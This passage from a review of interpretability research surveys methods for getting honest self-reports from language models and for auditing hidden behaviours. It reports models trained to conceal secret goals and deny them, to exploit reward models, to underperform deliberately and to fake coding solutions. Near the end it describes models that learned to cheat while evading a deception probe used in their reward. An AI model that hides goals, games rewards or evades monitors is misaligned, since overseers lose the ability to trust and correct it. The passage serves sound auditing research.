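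Errors in the experiments also become errors in the "correct" answers. Belinda Li and colleagues examined 100 feature descriptions that had scored zero. They attributed only about 27 to real mistakes by the explainer and more than 40 to poor reference labels.

This design leaves the original model unchanged, so it loses no capability. As with a separate solver and translator, the developer pays for a second model, which produces the explanation.

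### Does trained honesty carry over?

Developers most need honest reports about behaviour they didn't foresee and so couldn't include in the training examples. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, November 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on only 770 short conversations. In half of them the model gave a false answer to a school-level question and admitted it when asked. In the rest it answered correctly and said so.

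They then gave the model tasks with a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when these cost far more, and told it to keep the goal confidential. When questioned, the original model always denied having a secret goal. The trained model almost always admitted it, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases when it had none. The F1 score for detecting secret goals rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. The trained model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, and pursued the secret goals as successfully as it had before training.

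Another experiment used hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. When the training examples labelled answers by whether they were actually true, the honesty mostly failed to carry over. When the labels matched the model's mistaken beliefs instead, much of it did carry over. A judge that knows the right answer better than the model does could therefore train the model to repeat the judge's verdict instead of reporting its own belief.

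The secret goal and the order to hide it were both in the model's instructions, so the model could have confessed because training made it less obedient. The trained model did become less obedient in general, following the developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones 61% of the time instead of 72%. Chloe Li and colleagues think this contributed to the confessions but wasn't the main cause.

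#### Goals learned in training

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Llama-3.3-70B that researchers had trained to exploit invented preferences of a reward model, such as one for country populations in brackets, and to deny doing so. Dietz and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can switch on and off, to review the model's answers honestly.

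With the adapter on, the model flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited these preferences and cleared 95.3% of the others. Without it, the model flagged none. An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B reviewing the same answers flagged 46.1%. It hadn't had the review training, so that comparison alone can't show that the adapter used hidden knowledge. The written reviews are better evidence because they often named the invented preferences, which an outside reviewer couldn't have known about. Accuracy was just as high when the adapter's training left out every topic related to exploiting rewards.

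The adapter did very badly at spotting made-up statistics unless it had been trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model may invent a figure without representing it internally as false, in which case it has no hidden knowledge to report.

#### One adapter for many models

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single adapter on hundreds of models with known behaviours, then applied it to new ones. With the adapter, 50 of 56 models that had hidden behaviours and were trained to deny them described the right behaviour at least sometimes. Larger models gained more. On unseen models of the kinds used in training, accuracy rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion.

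On two models that deliberately underperformed, the adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses, but it also did so in 15.8% of responses from models with other hidden behaviours. Occasional correct reports are useful only if false ones are rare. On a model like the one Dietz and colleagues studied, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 behaviours, compared with 2 for the unaided model, but never the underlying goal of pleasing a reward model.

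Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, retested this adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, one of which had no hidden behaviour. They asked each version 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five responses was right. The adapter succeeded on every question for a model that mixed French phrases into its English and on none for a model that switched entirely to French. At least 99% of the responses for the second model described a behaviour it didn't have. Across all eight versions, 59% of responses named a wrong behaviour.

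Their own method trains a new adapter for each model, using the data that gave the model its behaviour. It raised the average success rate from 39% to 66% and cut the share of responses naming a wrong behaviour to 29%, though independent raters' labels suggest a smaller reduction. They also tested it at five points in the French-switching model's training. Success stayed at or below 8% until the model had learned to switch languages, then rose above 50%, whereas an adapter that only repeated the training data would have succeeded from the start.

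The rate of false confessions also depends on the underlying model. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B about four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as promoting itself, and it confessed to them in 17.5% to 20% of cases. Two Qwen models did so in 0% to 2.5%. A developer therefore needs other evidence before acting on an admission from Llama-3.3-70B, the model that Dietz and colleagues and Shenoy and colleagues used for their main experiments.

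### What honest reports cost

Chloe Li and colleagues found no significant loss in performance on three hard tests of science, mathematics and expert knowledge when they told the trained model to reason step by step. Without that instruction, it often gave short answers with no reasoning, like those in its training data, and did worse. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li report that the method also makes the model give more wrong answers to questions similar to those it was trained on. This is unsurprising, since half the training examples teach it to answer falsely.

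In the original study, the honesty largely failed to carry over when the model learned only to admit false answers already present in the conversation, without learning to give them. The follow-up's title asserts the opposite, that training on mistakes the model wouldn't make itself generalises better. If that result holds up, developers could avoid teaching the model to give false answers.

A developer can also leave the working model unchanged. Dietz and colleagues switch their adapter off while the model answers, so it can't affect the answers. In the most accurate version, the model must then process the whole conversation again with the adapter on. A version that reuses the original computation needs less computation overall, but its overall accuracy was 85% to 87% instead of 96%.

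Chloe Li and colleagues tried a similar separation by having the trained GPT-4.1 answer questions about conversations that the untrained GPT-4.1 had produced. The model doing the tasks therefore lost no capability. The trained model detected secret goals slightly less well than when it had done the tasks itself, and revealed noticeably fewer details. It also became easier to mislead when its instructions included an innocent cover story to give if questioned.

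## Explaining unconstrained models afterward

A self-report is text that a model has learned to write, even when the model was trained to report on itself. Post-hoc tools instead work on a finished model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, and leave its capability unchanged.

### What each tool produces

Suppose a language model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A researcher wants to know whether the model first worked out that the state is Texas or had memorised the answer.

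Saliency scores, also called feature-importance scores, estimate how much each part of the input affects the output. A common choice is the size of the gradient, |∂s/∂xᵢ|, where s is the model's score for "Austin" and xᵢ is one of the numbers that represent a word. Here "Dallas" might get 0.6 and "capital" 0.3. The method assumes that the effect of a tiny change to a word shows how much the word mattered. Even when that is true, the scores cover only the input, so they can't show whether the model used Texas as a middle step.

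A probe, the kind of simple predictor that Koh and colleagues fitted to their image networks, can look for that step. Here it would learn to tell activations for sentences about Texas from activations for other sentences:

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are fitted numbers, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If p is high when the model reads "Dallas", its activations contain information about Texas. The researcher has to guess in advance what to look for, and the method assumes that a weighted sum can pick it out. As with the bird classifiers, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

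Sparse autoencoders don't need a guess. They try to undo superposition, the spreading of each feature over many neurons, by rewriting the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training minimises the error in this sum plus a penalty on the strengths f, so most strengths are zero for any given word. The output is a list of active features. It might include one at strength 4 whose strongest examples all mention Texas, and one at strength 2 for capital cities. A person or another model has to name each feature by reading the examples that activate it most strongly. The method assumes that the model stores concepts as directions that can be added together, and that the dictionary includes the ones that matter.

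Attribution graphs link such features into steps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, where they work. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a more readable replacement for the model's neurons, in this case with 30 million features.
2. For one prompt, add error terms that make up the difference between the replacement and the real model.
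3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and drop the weak links.
4. Group related features by hand and label the groups.
5. Suppress or swap a group in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

For the Dallas question, the graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin", alongside a shortcut that skipped "Texas". When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the middle step, because the prompt didn't mention California. According to *ADAG* (2026), which tries to automate the labelling, researchers have since found a very similar two-step circuit in Llama 3.1 8B.

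The newest of these tools, the natural language autoencoder, describes a model's activations in sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces the method, which uses two further copies of the model. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. For the Dallas question, the description might mention a city in Texas and a state capital about to be named. The other copy, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a small reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original activation and ĥ is the estimate.

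This method assumes that a text good enough to rebuild an activation describes it accurately. The reward doesn't require that, or even readable text, so the two copies could develop a private code like the one between a selector and a predictor. To address this, the team first trained the verbaliser on ordinary summaries, then checked for a code by paraphrasing its descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the meaning of the text.

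### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Using an attribution graph, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One path approximates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path computes only the exact last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activating a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The model combines these results and answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

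The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its reply described the method taught in schools: adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. But the graph for this conversation contained the same approximate and last-digit features as before and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned to add by whatever means reduced its errors.

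The last-digit feature was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18. This test supports the graph better than the arithmetic prompt alone could, because the same feature had the predicted effect in a different task.

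The team estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the published cases are among those successes. Even in these cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The method itself causes some of these gaps. The error terms in step 2 represent computation that the replacement failed to reproduce, and nobody can interpret them. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given. If a model answers a multiple-choice question by attending to the correct option, the graph can show the link from that option to the answer without explaining how the model identified it as correct. Lindsey and colleagues warn that in a safety audit their method would quite possibly miss the computation that mattered, so finding no problems is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

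### Pando: 720 models with known rules

Explanations of a commercial model are hard to check because nobody knows the correct ones. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) made the correct explanations known by training 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, each on its own decision rule. Every input lists ten fields, and the model answers yes or no to a question such as whether to buy a car, pick a film or break a safety policy. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. For example, a model might break the policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

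A third of the models learned only to answer. Another third also learned to give a true rationale, naming the fields that decided the case. The rest learned to give a false rationale based on a rule that shared no fields with the real one.

The test was to predict a model's answers to new inputs. GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool on the same ten, and wrote down a guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other inputs. For comparison, the team tried plain questioning, starting the model's reply with its own answer and the word "because" and letting it continue.

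Zhong and colleagues designed the three groups around a problem in earlier tests. If a model will reveal its rule when someone asks properly, a tool that seems to reveal the rule may have added nothing. They proved that a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√( ½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

where Y is the model's answer to a new input X, W is the tool's output, D is the set of ten answered inputs and V is the model's own rationale. If the tool adds 0.02 units of information (in nats) to what D and V already supply, the gain can't exceed 10 percentage points. If the rationale already gives away the whole rule, the gain is zero.

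The table gives the average accuracy for each group of 240 models. Most figures are uncertain by about two points either way.

| Given in addition to the ten answers | No rationale | True rationale | False rationale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's reply to "because" | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient scores | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
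| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Attribution graphs | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Search for matching trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Relevance patching refines gradient scores by changing how the calculation passes back through the layers. The logit lens translates a middle layer's activity into words as if that layer were the last.

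Asking the models worked best when they had learned true rationales. When they had learned false ones, asking did slightly worse than using the ten answers alone, and only the two gradient-based tools helped. The features and graphs that researchers developed to look deeper into models did not reliably help.

The last row of the table shows that a program that doesn't look inside the model nearly tied with the best tool on models with false rationales. The program searches for decision trees consistent with the ten answers and takes a vote among them. It had the advantage of assuming that the rule was a tree, but its score weakens even the good result, because it shows that better use of inputs and outputs can achieve much of what relevance patching did.

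The tool helped more with finding which fields mattered than with recovering the whole rule. Among models with no rationale, relevance patching raised the F1 score for naming the right fields from 61.6 to 78.4. For rules with four fields, the score rose from 34.0 to 56.7, but accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Knowing the four fields is not enough to recover the rule, because a four-field rule is a tree with 15 branching points, and each can have its own threshold.

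#### Why most of the tools failed

Zhong and colleagues examined why each tool's scores for a field varied. In relevance patching, 55.5% of the variation came from whether the field was in the rule, after allowing for which field it was and what value it had. The share was 19% for plain gradients and 2.3% or less for the logit lens and three ways of using sparse autoencoders. Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens scores came from which field it was.

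These tools probably detected real representations. A car's colour appears in the input, so the model represents it, and a tool that detects representations will find it whether or not the rule uses colour. Gradients do better because they measure how colour affects the answer.

A coding agent then spent about 25 hours trying to improve on these results, testing 78 variants for roughly $600. It gained one or two points over relevance patching, mostly within the margin of error, and found no new source of information.

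Pando presents the failures as worrying because its test is easier than real auditing, with short rules and named fields. But the test put attribution graphs at a disadvantage. GPT-5.1 had to interpret them without running any experiments, whereas Lindsey and colleagues group the features by hand and then test their interpretation by intervening on the model. The result shows that raw output from these tools adds little to ten examples, but it doesn't show what a skilled person with more time could do.

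### Hunting for hidden behaviours

A second benchmark, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), lets the investigator experiment. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests or faking solutions to programming problems. The models were also trained not to confess. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right.

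With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a helper model to produce many varied prompts and collected the replies without examining the model's internals, for instance by having the target continue raw text outside the chat format, which raised success to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little overall. Pushing the model's activations in an "honest" direction cut success to 22.3%, partly because the altered models reported faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

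Some individual results were better than the averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it also had sparse autoencoder features about regulation and criticism of government. But with each of two prompting tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

Sheshadri and colleagues also describe cases where a tool found the right evidence but the agent didn't use it. For the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder produced a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger investigator might have followed the clue, so the failure was partly due to Claude Haiku 4.5.

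The target model's training mattered as much as the tool. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. On these models, tools that read or altered activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, those tools made results slightly worse. Nobody knows which of these kinds of model a naturally deceptive model would resemble.

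#### An audit with natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders did better than other tools on one such task. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive to exploit a reward model's invented preferences. Dietz and colleagues studied the same kind of motive in Llama. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditing agent without access to the target's training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoders and less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

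That is a clear improvement but still a failure in at least 85% of runs. The improvement may also not come purely from reading activations, because the verbaliser began as a copy of the target and its own weights contained whatever the target had learned about the reward model. The paper's interpretation is that training the verbaliser drew out this knowledge. Where the knowledge came from doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but it matters to someone who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer, because the verbaliser could supply a motive that played no part in that answer.

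The best support for the method is a case in which outside evidence confirmed it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a question in English. The descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned a Russian speaker long before the reply began, and in one conversation before any plausible cue in the user's message. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

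Other findings have no such confirmation. Descriptions of Claude's activations indicated that the model believed it was being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of conversations with real users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't observe what the model believes, so they checked whether the measure changed as expected. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged. Pushing the activations towards "this is a test" raised it, and pushing them away lowered it. These checks support comparisons between tests but not the 26% as an absolute rate.

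### Explanations that mislead

Descriptions from natural language autoencoders contain many false statements about the text the model was reading, and further training didn't reduce them. The errors are usually close to the truth. For example, a description produced from a passage on Korean history included a historical source that wasn't in the passage. Anthropic's researchers therefore trust themes more than details, and claims that recur over several neighbouring words more than claims that appear once. An invented motive is much harder to catch than an invented source, which anyone can check by rereading the passage.

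Saliency maps can look convincing even when they have almost nothing to do with the model. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones, and some popular kinds of map hardly changed. Those maps mainly traced the outlines of objects in the picture. A map that stays the same when the trained weights are replaced can't be explaining what the network learned. Maps made from plain gradients did change, so the problem is with particular methods, not saliency maps in general.

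Two sound methods can give different explanations of the same prediction. Suppose a bank's model approves anyone with either a high income or large savings, using the score min(x + y, 1), and an applicant has both, so x = 1 and y = 1. A tiny change to either number leaves the score at 1, so the gradient gives both an importance of zero. Setting either number to 0 also leaves the score at 1. A method that raises both numbers gradually from 0 and adds up each one's effect gives each an importance of 0.5. All three results are correct, but they measure slightly different things, and an applicant who received only one would not know what it measured.

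#### True of the model, false of the world

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a model can mislead people who want to learn about something other than the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider scientists who train a network to predict some natural phenomenon, explain the network, and present the explanation as a discovery about nature. The scientists have usually checked that the model's predictions match what happens and that the explanation matches the model.

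Suppose a network predicts storms accurately from weather instruments, and a tool correctly finds that it relies on a falling barometer. The barometer still doesn't cause storms. Oh and Jin argue that better predictions and more faithful explanations can't identify the cause, because checking a prediction uses only outcomes and checking an explanation uses only the model, so neither check examines the mechanism that produces storms.

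They accept that such explanations can suggest hypotheses, as long as scientists then use independent theory or experiments on the phenomenon itself. The argument applies equally to circuits, and it doesn't depend on the model being opaque. For example, a readable rule list that predicts reoffending from age and prior offences doesn't show that either causes crime.

### Labour and compute

Explaining a finished model takes work and computing power. A trained researcher usually needs one to two hours with an attribution graph to understand broadly how the model handled a single prompt, and longer to test that explanation. That is fast for research but far too slow for a product that answers millions of prompts a day.

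Natural language autoencoders need less human labour and more computation. Training one for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Running it also takes a lot of computation, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing a 10,000-token transcript would take roughly five million tokens, which is about the practical limit. Probes and sparse autoencoders need far less computation to run, so a developer could apply them to every token and reserve the more compute-intensive tools for suspicious cases.

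Spending more doesn't make the explanation complete. The natural language autoencoders that Anthropic tested captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations at the one layer they read. That percentage measures how accurately the activations can be reconstructed from the autoencoders' text, not how many of the text's statements are true.

### Using a tool's score as a reward

Training did not reward the models in these experiments for fooling the tools, because the tools' output never affected training. That would change if a developer used the output in the reward, for example by penalising a model whenever a probe's score for deception was high.

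Some early results were encouraging. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites work in which penalising a probe's score made a model less sycophantic. It also cites a study in which training with a lie detector produced either honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up, and another in which models learned to evade simple probes but not more elaborate ones.

Two sources from November 2026 report different results on whether a probe stays reliable when models are trained against it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) penalised models when a probe indicated that they were cheating on their tasks. Most still learned to cheat, and they performed worse than models that didn't cheat. Their internal activity also shifted so that the probe no longer detected the cheating. But *Honesty Is a Race* cites a 2026 study in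 which a probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable even though its score was part of the reward. This result depended on the training algorithm seeing only the score and being unable to calculate how to change each activation to lower it.

The failed penalty was also more restricted in this way, so the restriction alone doesn't guarantee safety. The outcome probably depends on the task, the probe and the amount of training, but nobody has yet found a rule for predicting it. A developer who rewards a model based on a probe's score therefore needs another way to detect the same behaviour, one not used in training, to check whether the model has improved or only the score has.
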